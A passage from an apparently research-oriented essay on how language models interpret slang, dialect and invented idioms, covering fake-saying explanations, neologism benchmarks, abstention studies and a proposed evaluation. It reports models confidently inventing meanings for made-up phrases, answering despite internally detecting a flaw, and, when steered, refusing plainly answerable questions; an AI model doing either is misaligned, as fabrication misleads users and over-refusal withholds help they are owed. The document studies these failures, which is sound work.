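Very little is public about how well the tool works. DW's *Australia trials AI to decode Gen Z slang in predator cases* (2025) reported that police were already testing it, but the speech mentioned only a prototype in development. Thorbecke asked the AFP for more information for the column *Alpha slang is brain rot for artificial intelligence which can’t keep up*, but the AFP replied that the speech was all it could provide. Microsoft had not answered by the time the column appeared.

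Later statements add nothing about the prototype's accuracy. In a 2026 speech about the force's use of AI, *AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett address*, Barrett promised that AI would not make decisions affecting people's rights and noted that Australian courts do not readily accept it, but she didn't mention the slang tool. The Australian Federal Police's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* lists translation and a large language model among the force's capabilities, but no tool for slang or emojis. Police left detailed uses out of the statement to protect sensitive methods, so the tool's absence doesn't show that they have abandoned it.

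An October 2026 revision of that statement commits the force to "well-designed and tested systems" (APS AI Tracker, *Australian Federal Police*, 2026). More than a year after the announcement, there appear to be no published error rates for the prototype, and no public account of whether it reports confidence or can flag messages it can't interpret.

The share of the tool's flags that were right would depend on where police used it. Suppose it correctly identified 85% of coded messages and 85% of innocent ones. On a suspect's phone where 20% of 10,000 messages were coded, it would flag 1,700 coded messages and 1,200 innocent ones, so 59% of its flags would be right. In a large public chat group where 0.1% of messages were coded, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Barrett's announcement did not explain how police would obtain the messages or choose which ones to scan.

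Errors also build up over a conversation. If each innocent message had a 15% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a conversation of 20 such messages would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.85²⁰). Real errors would probably cluster, because a tool that misreads a harmless expression will tend to repeatedly flag the people who use that expression.

The AFP requires a person to review machine-produced material before anyone uses it in an operational decision. This review protects better against false alarms than against bad translations. An officer who saw only Llama's version of the Incels post would find no mention of suicide or murder and might take no further action. To catch such an error, the officer would need the original wording, a warning beside anything the tool couldn't decode, and access to someone who knows the slang, like the local experts the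 Chicago researchers worked with.

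## New slang and invented sayings

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown above the search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which supposedly meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes similar results for sayings its reporter invented, even though Google also reported no matches for the exact words.

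The explanations could be inventive. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview for "You can't golf without a fish" suggested that a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape. The software developer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a detailed explanation with two links about "black swans", a term for rare disasters. The links had nothing to do with the saying, but they made the explanation look better supported.

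Google told Android Authority that when someone makes a nonsensical or "false premise" search, its systems look for the most relevant results, but little web content may be available. It calls these gaps "data voids" and said it had made changes so that AI Overviews would appear for them less often. Google (2024) had named nonsensical queries as a weakness a year earlier, after an overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?"

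*Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, AI Overviews still often appeared when Google couldn't match a query to any page. In one overview, Google answered a random-looking query by suggesting that it might be a typo and asking what the user needed. That reply makes sense for random letters, but the badger saying uses ordinary words arranged like a proverb.

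### Two claims in one answer

The badger explanation was wrong to present the saying as one people use. Its interpretation, that you can't trick someone twice, was a reasonable guess at what someone would mean by the saying, and Engadget called it a logical attempt.

A guess like this can be useful if the model labels it as one. People often invent sayings and expect listeners to work them out. If a friend says the badger line, the user wants to know what the friend meant, even if no one has said it before. An article on Magzter reports that ChatGPT 4o replied that the phrase was not common, suggested meanings based on similar idioms and asked for more information.

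A model needs separate confidence estimates for whether a saying is established and for what a speaker would mean by it. It might be 2% confident that the badger saying is established and 70% confident that a speaker would intend the meaning given in the overview. There is no reason to multiply them, because the guess about the speaker can be right even if the saying is new. But an English learner who saw only the 70% might start using the saying as a traditional proverb.

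### Why invented phrases make a clean test

Researchers usually struggle to establish the right reading of community speech because insiders disagree, for example about reclaimed slurs. A model may also have memorised the explanation of a famous lyric. Newly invented phrases avoid both problems, because researchers know they aren't established expressions and a model can't have memorised meanings for them. A model that confidently describes one as a common saying has failed to detect a gap in its knowledge.

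An invented phrase only works as a test while it is new. Many articles have discussed the badger saying, so a recent model may recognise it as a famous fake. Nobody has used invented phrases to mean anything, so they also provide no reference reading for the second claim.

In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) developed an early version of the method, using invented terms instead of sayings. They asked GPT-3.5 to make up 1,000 terms on 20 topics, searched the web for each one in quotation marks, and discarded the 210 that already appeared online. They then wrote questions that combined an invented term with a real one, and control questions that contained only real terms.

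GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B gave valid answers to fewer than 6% of the questions that paired a real term with an invented one. A valid answer handled the real term correctly and either rejected the invented term or admitted not knowing it. Llama 2 also marked the answers, and the researchers estimated that such automatic marking was wrong 6% of the time. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but the models clearly failed most of the time.

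Newer models have the same weakness. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms. Even frontier models often failed to abstain, especially when a question presumed that the term existed, as a search for "You can't lick a badger twice meaning" does.

### Fake Persian proverbs

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, applied the method to Persian idioms and proverbs. They created 200 fakes of four kinds:

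- a real expression with one important word changed, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds" instead of "The moon won't stay behind the clouds"
- a real expression with its meaning reversed, such as "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy"
- a new expression that imitates the structure of a proverb
- a new expression built around Persian customs, occupations or historical figures.

GPT-4o drafted the last two kinds. Native speakers then edited them and confirmed that none of the fakes appeared in dictionaries or normal usage.

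Six models judged every fake twice, once when asked "is it fake?" and once when asked "is it real?" The table shows how often they accepted a fake as real. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accepted when asked "is it fake?" | Accepted when asked "is it real?" | Accepted both times | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
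| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 24.5% |

The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. DeepSeek-V3 did almost perfectly on one question and poorly on the other because it answered "no" to both for most of the fakes, denying first that the saying was fake and then that it was real. A model that always answered "no" would accept every fake on the first question and reject every fake on the second. The study's appendix swaps the two prompts. If the appendix is right, the models tended to answer "yes" instead, but they contradicted themselves just as often.

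An operator could use these contradictions as a warning. If DeepSeek-V3 gave a verdict only when its two answers agreed, it would accept 2.5% of the fakes but abstain on 61.5% of them. Gemma 3 would still accept 71%, because it usually gave the same wrong verdict both times. The models answered only yes or no, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration. All six are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

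### When a model rejects everything

The detection test contained no real proverbs, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose three models judge 100 real expressions and 100 invented ones:

| Model | Real expressions accepted | Invented expressions accepted | Correct on the invented ones | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
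| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

The useless first model does better than the useful third one when they are compared only on invented expressions. The first model would also tell people that their own slang doesn't exist.

Qwen3-235B rejected 95.5% of the fakes when asked whether they were real, but it might well have rejected many real idioms too, because it did poorly on other tests of Persian idioms. When Hosseini and colleagues gave it the meaning of a real idiom and asked for the idiom, it was right at most 10% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-4.1. When it translated English idioms into Persian, 94% of its answers were invented or word-for-word translations.

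On HypoTermQA's control questions, which contained only real terms, 21.7% of GPT-3.5's answers and 29.8% of Llama 2's described a term as nonexistent or gave it the wrong meaning.

The invented items also have to resemble the real ones. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared entries in an online slang dictionary with slang made up by GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models coined new words far more often than they gave old words new senses. Sex, profanity and money were common topics in the human slang, while GPT-4o's definitions often used words like "energy", "excitement" and "playful". If a test mixed the two, a model could score well by rejecting the cheerful items, without knowing any slang. Human writers should therefore create at least some of the invented items.

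### Slang that models know unevenly

A model that judges expressions by familiarity will make more mistakes on some communities' slang than on others'. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a difference in much older models. They collected slang from the subtitles of 50 American and 50 British films and paired it with plain equivalents, matching "that jacket is blazing" with "that jacket is excellent", for example. For each pair, they divided the probability a model gave the slang word by the probability it gave the plain one.

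BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all had higher ratios for American slang than for British slang, though the gap was smaller for GPT-3. The models also gave lower probabilities to contemporary slang than to older slang. Sun and colleagues call this probability "confidence", but, like perplexity, it doesn't measure confidence in a reading. The comparison of American and British slang used only 59 American pairs and 161 British ones.

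Most of the models were better at detecting British slang than American slang, apparently because British slang was less familiar. Among 32 examples, BERT and RoBERTa were less likely to detect a slang word if they had given it a high probability. GPT-3 showed the same tendency, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. A word's unexpectedness may therefore help a model detect that it is slang.

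*Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on slang from Australia and India, such as the Indian English *prepone*, which means to move an event to an earlier time. The models had to fill a gap in a sentence. When they could write anything, they produced the exact slang expression only 2% to 4% of the time. That is a harsh standard, because "Wow" fits many sentences as well as the Australian "Far out". When they chose from four options, their average accuracy was 44% for Australian slang and 54% for Indian slang, compared with 25% for guessing.

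The gap between the two countries may partly reflect which expressions were in the test. Dilsiz and colleagues started with lists from Wiktionary, and one local annotator per country removed irrelevant or wrong entries. Only 313 of 2,540 Australian candidates and 64 of 940 Indian ones remained. The study included no invented slang and didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models could identify the expressions they didn't understand.

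### Words newer than the model

Even a model that knows existing slang very well will meet words that appeared after its training data ended. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each one, and tested 21 models on words from before and after their training cutoffs. The models had to define a word given either alone or with one sentence that used it. The table shows the share of correct definitions for three of the models.

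| Model | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% | 25.8% | 71.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% | 19.5% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% | 11.2% | 62.2% | 41.8% |

A single sentence of context roughly doubled the accuracy of Gemini and GPT-5.6 on the newer words and nearly quadrupled Claude's. These models still failed to define about half or more of the words. The results for GPT-5.6 and Claude are probably based on only a few words, because their training cutoffs were in early 2026.

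Kim and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, just like an invented definition. GPT-5.6 failed to define about 80% of the newer words when given only the word, but the score doesn't show how often it admitted that it didn't know. The scores for the queer slang definitions have the same flaw.

A model may not know a word even if the word is older than the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, tested nine models on 1,785 words that had appeared in Korean news since 2020. Average scores on most tasks were only 30 to 50 out of 100, although most of the models were released after a large share of the words had appeared. Lee and colleagues suggest that the words may be rare in training data. They excluded expressions used only within particular groups, which are probably rarer still.

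Real new words can look as strange as invented ones. One Korean coinage in Kim and colleagues' collection respells *bibimmyeon*, a noodle dish, with the characters its stylised lettering resembles. A model that dismissed every odd spelling as a typo would reject it. The collection leaves out new senses of old words because they are hard to date, so it can't be used to test whether a model notices that a familiar word like *kitchen* has a sense it doesn't know.

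### What a web search adds

A model that can search the web can look up an expression it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues report that searching narrowed the gap on new words but didn't close it. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because people use much of their slang in speech and private chats that search engines don't cover.

Suppose people ask about 1,000 expressions, 900 real and 100 invented, and a search never finds an invented one. The table shows how likely an expression is to be real if the search finds nothing.

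| Share of real expressions that the search finds | Real expressions not found | Invented expressions not found | Chance that an expression not found is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

If p is the share of expressions that are real and s is the share of real ones that the search finds, the chance in the last column is

P(real | not found) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

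The first row might describe well-known English proverbs, which appear in countless books and lists, so an empty search is good evidence that someone made the saying up. For a neighbourhood's spoken slang, s could easily be 50% or lower, and most of the expressions the search missed would be real. The quoted searches in HypoTermQA are therefore a better way to check invented technical terms than invented slang. To confirm that nobody uses a made-up slang word, researchers would also have to ask local speakers.

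Finding an expression online doesn't prove that people use it. The local annotators in Dilsiz and colleagues' study rejected about 90% of the slang candidates from the web. A search for the badger saying now finds plenty of pages, all because of the original mistake.

Google's policy of showing fewer AI Overviews for data voids prevents some false explanations, but it also leaves people without help on slang that nobody has written about. A chatbot could instead say it found no record of the expression, offer a guess labelled as one, and ask for the sentence in which the user heard it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, adding one such sentence raised the commercial models' average accuracy on words newer than their training data from 11% to 31%.

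## When models decline to answer, and whose speech it affects

Few experiments on community speech allow "I don't understand" or a clarifying question as a response. Most of what researchers know about abstention comes from questions in ordinary English. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tests 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight.

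An answer counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified every answer and was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled.

The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on a dataset about unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, and caused few extra abstentions on answerable questions.

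Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers pushes models towards definite ones. A model trained only on problems that have answers can earn a reward by guessing but never by abstaining.

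### Visible and hidden gaps

AbstentionBench sorts its questions into six kinds, some of which resemble missing cultural context.

| Kind of question | Example | Closest case in community speech |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified intent | A question that doesn't say which country it is about | A remark whose speaker or target is unknown |
| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details | A post cut off from its thread |
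| Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training | A word newer than the model |
| False premise | A question that assumes something untrue | An invented saying presented as a real one |
| Subjective | A question that depends on personal views | A post whose irony divides insiders |
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem | None, because insiders know the meaning |

Underspecified questions are the closest match to speech that a model lacks the context to read. Some contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Others, from a dataset on social bias, can lead a model to fill a gap with a stereotype, as a moderation system might when it guesses who wrote a slur. In one series of models, fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when context was missing.

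The resemblance is limited because most of these questions are unanswerable for everyone. Insiders understand a line of slang, so whether a model should abstain depends on whether it has learned that slang. Only the stale questions depend on the model in this way, since their labels depend on when the models' training data ended. Anyone who tries to work out the answer to the dog question will also notice that the weight is missing. "Your kitchen is a mess" looks complete, so a model could score 100% on AbstentionBench and still misread that sentence instead of abstaining.

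### Doubts that don't reach the answer

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't detect a problem, or because it detects one and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found strong signs of the second. They gave five reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact or contained some other flaw. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time.

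The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's hidden states to predict whether a problem is answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were over 80% accurate. The models therefore contained information about the flaw that they often didn't use in their answers. When the researchers monitored this signal and prompted the model to abstain where appropriate, abstention rose to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

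A similar probe might help with speech that a model recognises as unfamiliar, but probably not with a word sense it has never learned.

Developers can also change what training rewards. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, observed that models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Their reward penalises this extra reasoning:

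r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here a is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 5:

- If it writes 20 sentences and then guesses, the reward is 0.125.
- If it writes 20 sentences and then abstains, the reward is 0.625.
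- If it abstains after 6 sentences, the reward is about 0.92.

After this training, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained on unanswerable questions about 18 percentage points more often, according to the paper's detailed results, though its summary gives a gain of 14.7%. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler reward for being right, with no penalty for length, also improved abstention, so the clearest benefit of the new reward is that it saves computation.

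Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people, who were better than the reasoning models at identifying the unanswerable ones. But people sometimes filled in missing context from their own lives. For example, a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name their own country's.

### Abstaining too much

It is easy to make a model abstain more often, but harder to make it abstain at the right times. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three models' hidden states on answerable and unanswerable questions to find an "abstention direction", then steered the models along it to make them abstain more often. Other researchers used the same technique, activation steering, to make models prefer AAE.

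When steered, the models abstained on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered. Steering them equally strongly in a random direction produced abstentions on no more than 13%. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra.

Steering also raised abstention on 50 conversational openers, from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama answered "Hey man, what's up?" by objecting that there was no earlier conversation or context. Much community speech is casual conversation, so a developer who tuned abstention only on quiz questions could make a model much worse at responding to it.

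A *safety refusal* looks like an abstention but has a different cause. It occurs when a model treats a request as harmful, whether or not the model understands the request. When Lim and colleagues steered models towards refusal, the responses cited safety and policy instead of missing information. De Kock and colleagues asked models to define extremist jargon, and some declined because of hate speech. A test that counted those replies as abstentions would overstate how often models abstain for lack of knowledge.

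*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that refusals depended on the identity users stated, and that models refused less often when users wrote in dialect. The models may have refused less because they were worse at recognising sensitive topics in dialect, rather than because they understood it better.

### The newest models

Abstention rates vary widely among recent models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". One version of the test included the correct answer among the other options, and a second version replaced it with another wrong answer.

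When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points).

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model can detect when no option is right. Astra had the best overall score, with 54% of its responses counted as correct across the two versions. A program that always abstained would score 50%, because abstaining is always correct in the second version.

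The published figures imply that in the version with the correct answer present, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong answer about 3% of the time. In the version without it, Astra chose a wrong answer about 26% of the time. Astra may often have picked the most plausible option without knowing the finding. A multiple-choice test of slang could hide the same weakness, because a model might find the right meaning by elimination but choose a wrong one if the right one were missing.

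The test also penalizes models that haven't learned the research. Abstaining is reasonable for them in both versions, but it counts as a mistake whenever the correct answer is present. Offering the option to abstain may also affect the results, since *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the prompt can cause some abstentions.

Models have improved at recalling facts without guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and doesn't penalise abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The best models scored only slightly above 0 on an earlier, easier set of questions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 on the 2026 version.

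Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% incorrectly and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Wrong answers would then account for more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. That share is only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. The third-lowest share, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, so a model doesn't need to know much to avoid guessing.

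All of these questions test factual recall, so the scores may not carry over to slang.

### When abstention widens the gap

Developers can keep a model from answering too readily by setting a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. This usually improves average results, but some groups may not benefit. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five collections of images and text. As the threshold rose, average accuracy rose on all five. On a collection of photos, however, accuracy fell for the group on which the classifier had been least accurate. Results for the worst-off group were mixed on three other collections, including a set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

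On the fifth dataset, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved for every group when the classifier answered only half of the questions. It rose from 65% to 75% for the lowest-scoring group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

The earlier example of 1,000 posts shows how this can happen if the model's confidence now varies from post to post. The model misreads 72 of the 900 mainstream posts and 28 of the 100 dialect posts. Suppose a threshold removes 100 mainstream posts, 50 of them misread, and 10 dialect posts, only one of them misread.

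| Posts | Answered | Errors | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 800 of 900 | 22 | 8% | 2.75% |
| Dialect | 90 of 100 | 27 | 28% | 30% |
| All | 890 of 1,000 | 49 | 10% | 5.5% |

The threshold raises the error rate on dialect posts and widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to about 27. An operator who looked only at the average would still consider it a success, because the overall error rate almost halves. Coverage wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is nearly equal, at 89% for mainstream posts and 90% for dialect.

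Jones and colleagues explain such results with a quantity called the *margin*, which is a model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold of τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy of the rest is

P(margin ≥ τ) / (P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ))

Accuracy on the posts the model still answers rises only if the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong readings than of the right ones. For the mainstream posts, it removes 69% of the wrong readings (50 of 72) and 6% of the right ones (50 of 828). For the dialect posts, it removes less than 4% of the wrong readings (1 of 28) and 12.5% of the right ones (9 of 72).

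If margins follow a bell-shaped curve, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily decreases it for one that starts below. Accuracy on the dialect posts starts at 72%, so it can fall only because the model is unusually confident in its errors. A model could make such errors by reading a familiar-looking word in its mainstream sense.

Jones and colleagues remedied this by training the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group before allowing it to abstain. Setting a threshold for abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires a group label for each training example.

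Their groups were not communities of speakers. In the toxicity data, for example, a comment's group depended on whether it mentioned Christianity. No one has published the same analysis for AAE or slang, so we don't know how often a threshold widens the gap for people who use them.

### Sending dialect to the back of the queue

A model can also harm dialect speakers by abstaining too often on what they write. Suppose another model makes the same errors on the 1,000 posts, but its threshold makes it abstain on 60 dialect posts, including 25 of the 28 it misread, and on no mainstream posts. Only 3 of the remaining 40 dialect posts are wrong, an error rate of 7.5%, slightly better than the 8% for mainstream posts. An auditor who compared only error rates would judge the model fair, but it gives no reading for 60% of the dialect posts, including 35 it had read correctly.

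This kind of imbalance already exists between languages. In the study of African languages, models could answer only 7.6% of the questions if their error rate was to stay as low as in English. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek, and warned them in the prompt that some might be unsolvable. Multilingual models declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

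Adapting a model to a language didn't fix this. A model adapted to Greek and another adapted to French each abstained most often in its own language, where it declined more unsolvable problems but also more solvable ones. Developers who adapt a model to a dialect should therefore check that it hasn't simply become less likely to answer that dialect's speakers.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that help people decide who gets a loan or who is likely to reoffend. If the system withholds its uncertain predictions, a person has to decide those cases alone. Groups with little training data are likely to have more of these cases, so they may face longer waits and less consistent decisions.

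Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule, such as a confidence threshold, can be unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act lists race as a protected characteristic, but not dialect, so a claim about dialect would probably depend on showing that the rule disadvantaged a racial group.

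Some researchers prefer an approach they call *selective friction*, in which the system shows its uncertain prediction with a warning. A translation tool could give a possible reading and mark it as doubtful. The user would still get some help, and the operator would not need a separate queue.

A warning may also make decisions worse. Sargeant and colleagues cite research which found that most lenders who overruled a model's predictions did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already advantaged. Their own argument is legal and uses hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show which approach would produce fewer errors.

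The value of human review for dialect depends heavily on who the reviewer is. The annotators who labelled harmless AAE tweets as toxic were human, and sending them more tweets would not have helped. A reviewer who speaks the dialect can correct a misreading, but even a good review makes dialect speakers wait longer than mainstream users.

### Comparing two versions of a post

A moderation system could compare its decisions on two versions of the same post instead of relying on a model's confidence. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested this in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. They used a program to rewrite 3,017 English posts in *code-mixed* Tamil and English, which combines the two languages in one sentence. A small multilingual classifier trained on English scored each post for hate. The system allowed posts with low scores, flagged those with high scores and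 sent the rest to a person.

Code-mixing the posts changed the system's decision on 26.5% of them. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged a version with a Tamil word and a different word order. The researchers then added a rule that sent a post to review whenever its two versions got different decisions, and compared this rule with a simple confidence threshold.

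| Posts and method | Sent to review | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Code-mixed | 29.7% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Code-mixed, confidence threshold | 41.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Code-mixed, disagreement rule | 35.5% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

The disagreement rule would reduce wrongful flags from 104 to 46 per 1,000 harmless code-mixed posts. It needed fewer reviews and allowed less hate than the confidence threshold, though it flagged more harmless posts. But reviewers would see over a third of all code-mixed posts, about two and a half times the share for English. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that this extra scrutiny and delay could fall on communities that often mix languages.

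The experiment probably makes the rule look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers had the original English version of every post, whereas a platform would have to translate what a user wrote. They also discarded about a quarter of the machine-written versions, so the test may leave out the hardest cases. The classifier was also much weaker than current models.

The rule could be applied to AAE by comparing a post with its SAE translation. This might catch cases where harmless dialect alone triggers a flag, but it would miss many errors that the translator also makes. A translator that misses the hair-related meaning of "kitchen" would leave "your kitchen is a mess" unchanged, so both versions would get the same decision and the sentence wouldn't reach a reviewer.

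## How to test whether a model knows it lacks context

Most tests of community speech measure accuracy but leave out confidence, abstention or both. The evaluation proposed below would measure all three on the same lines of text. It combines published methods that researchers have tried mainly on factual questions. No published test appears to combine them on slang or dialect.

### Four versions of each line

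Insiders would supply lines from their own speech and explain who said them and to whom. They would then help researchers write four versions of each line.

| Version | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Original alone | "Your kitchen is a mess." | Both readings with probabilities, or a question about who is speaking |
| Original with the deciding context | A hairdresser says to a client, "Your kitchen is a mess." | The hair reading, with more confidence |
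| Standard English paraphrase | A hairdresser says to a client, "The hair at the nape of your neck is a mess." | The hair reading, with high confidence |
| Invented control | A hairdresser says to a client, "Your pantry is a mess." | A tentative guess, with no claim that *pantry* is established slang |

Comparing the versions helps locate the cause of an error. If a model understands the paraphrase but misreads the original with its context, it probably doesn't know that *kitchen* can refer to hair, or doesn't use that knowledge. If it gets both wrong, the task may be too hard. A model that reads *kitchen* correctly but also describes *pantry* as a common word for hair is probably guessing from the setting.

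The control uses an ordinary word because a strange one would be too easy to spot. As with any invented phrase, insiders would first have to confirm that nobody uses the word that way.

The added context has to settle the meaning. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it has enough information for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille shows that it is the Paris in France. Researchers can check this by asking insiders whether the added context is enough.

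The context should not state the answer. If it mentioned the client's neck, a model could work out the kitchen line without knowing the slang. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) faced a similar problem in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, where they rewrote underspecified questions so that only one answer fitted. Accuracy consistently rose, which suggests that missing context had caused some of the errors, but they describe the result as an upper bound on what rewriting can achieve.

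### Reference readings from insiders

Several insiders would read each line alone and then with its context. Each time, they would write down what they think it means, whether they need to know more, and what they would ask. The Chicago researchers found that lines from one neighbourhood need readers from that neighbourhood.

Researchers should keep every insider's answer, not just the majority's, so that they can compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of answers. The answers also help to separate ignorance from ambiguity. If nine out of ten insiders understand a line without its context, a model that misreads it lacks knowledge that they have. If most of them ask for a missing fact, such as who is speaking, the line is ambiguous without it, and the model should respond with a clarifying question about that fact.

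### Letting the model answer, ask or abstain

The model would respond to each line twice, in separate runs. The first run would use an ordinary request, such as "What does my friend mean?" The second would tell the model it could give one reading, give several with probabilities, ask a question or abstain.

Both runs are necessary because models rarely mention ambiguity unprompted (Su and Cardie), while adding an extra option can make them abstain on problems they can solve (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*).

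For the confidence estimate, researchers could borrow a prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The prompt lists ten phrases and gives a probability range for each, such as 60% to 70% for "Likely", so researchers don't have to interpret the phrases afterwards.

A model that abstains should also give its best guess, as the prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) requires. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether abstaining prevented a mistake. *I-CALM* awards 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and deducts 1 point for a wrong answer. Under that scheme, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

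*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer every question before letting them abstain in a second phase. On 2,000 factual questions, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of those it had got wrong but also on 65.1% of those it had got right. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered from 64% to about 80%, but it answered only 28% of them and withheld more right answers than wrong ones.

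### A score that rewards honest abstention

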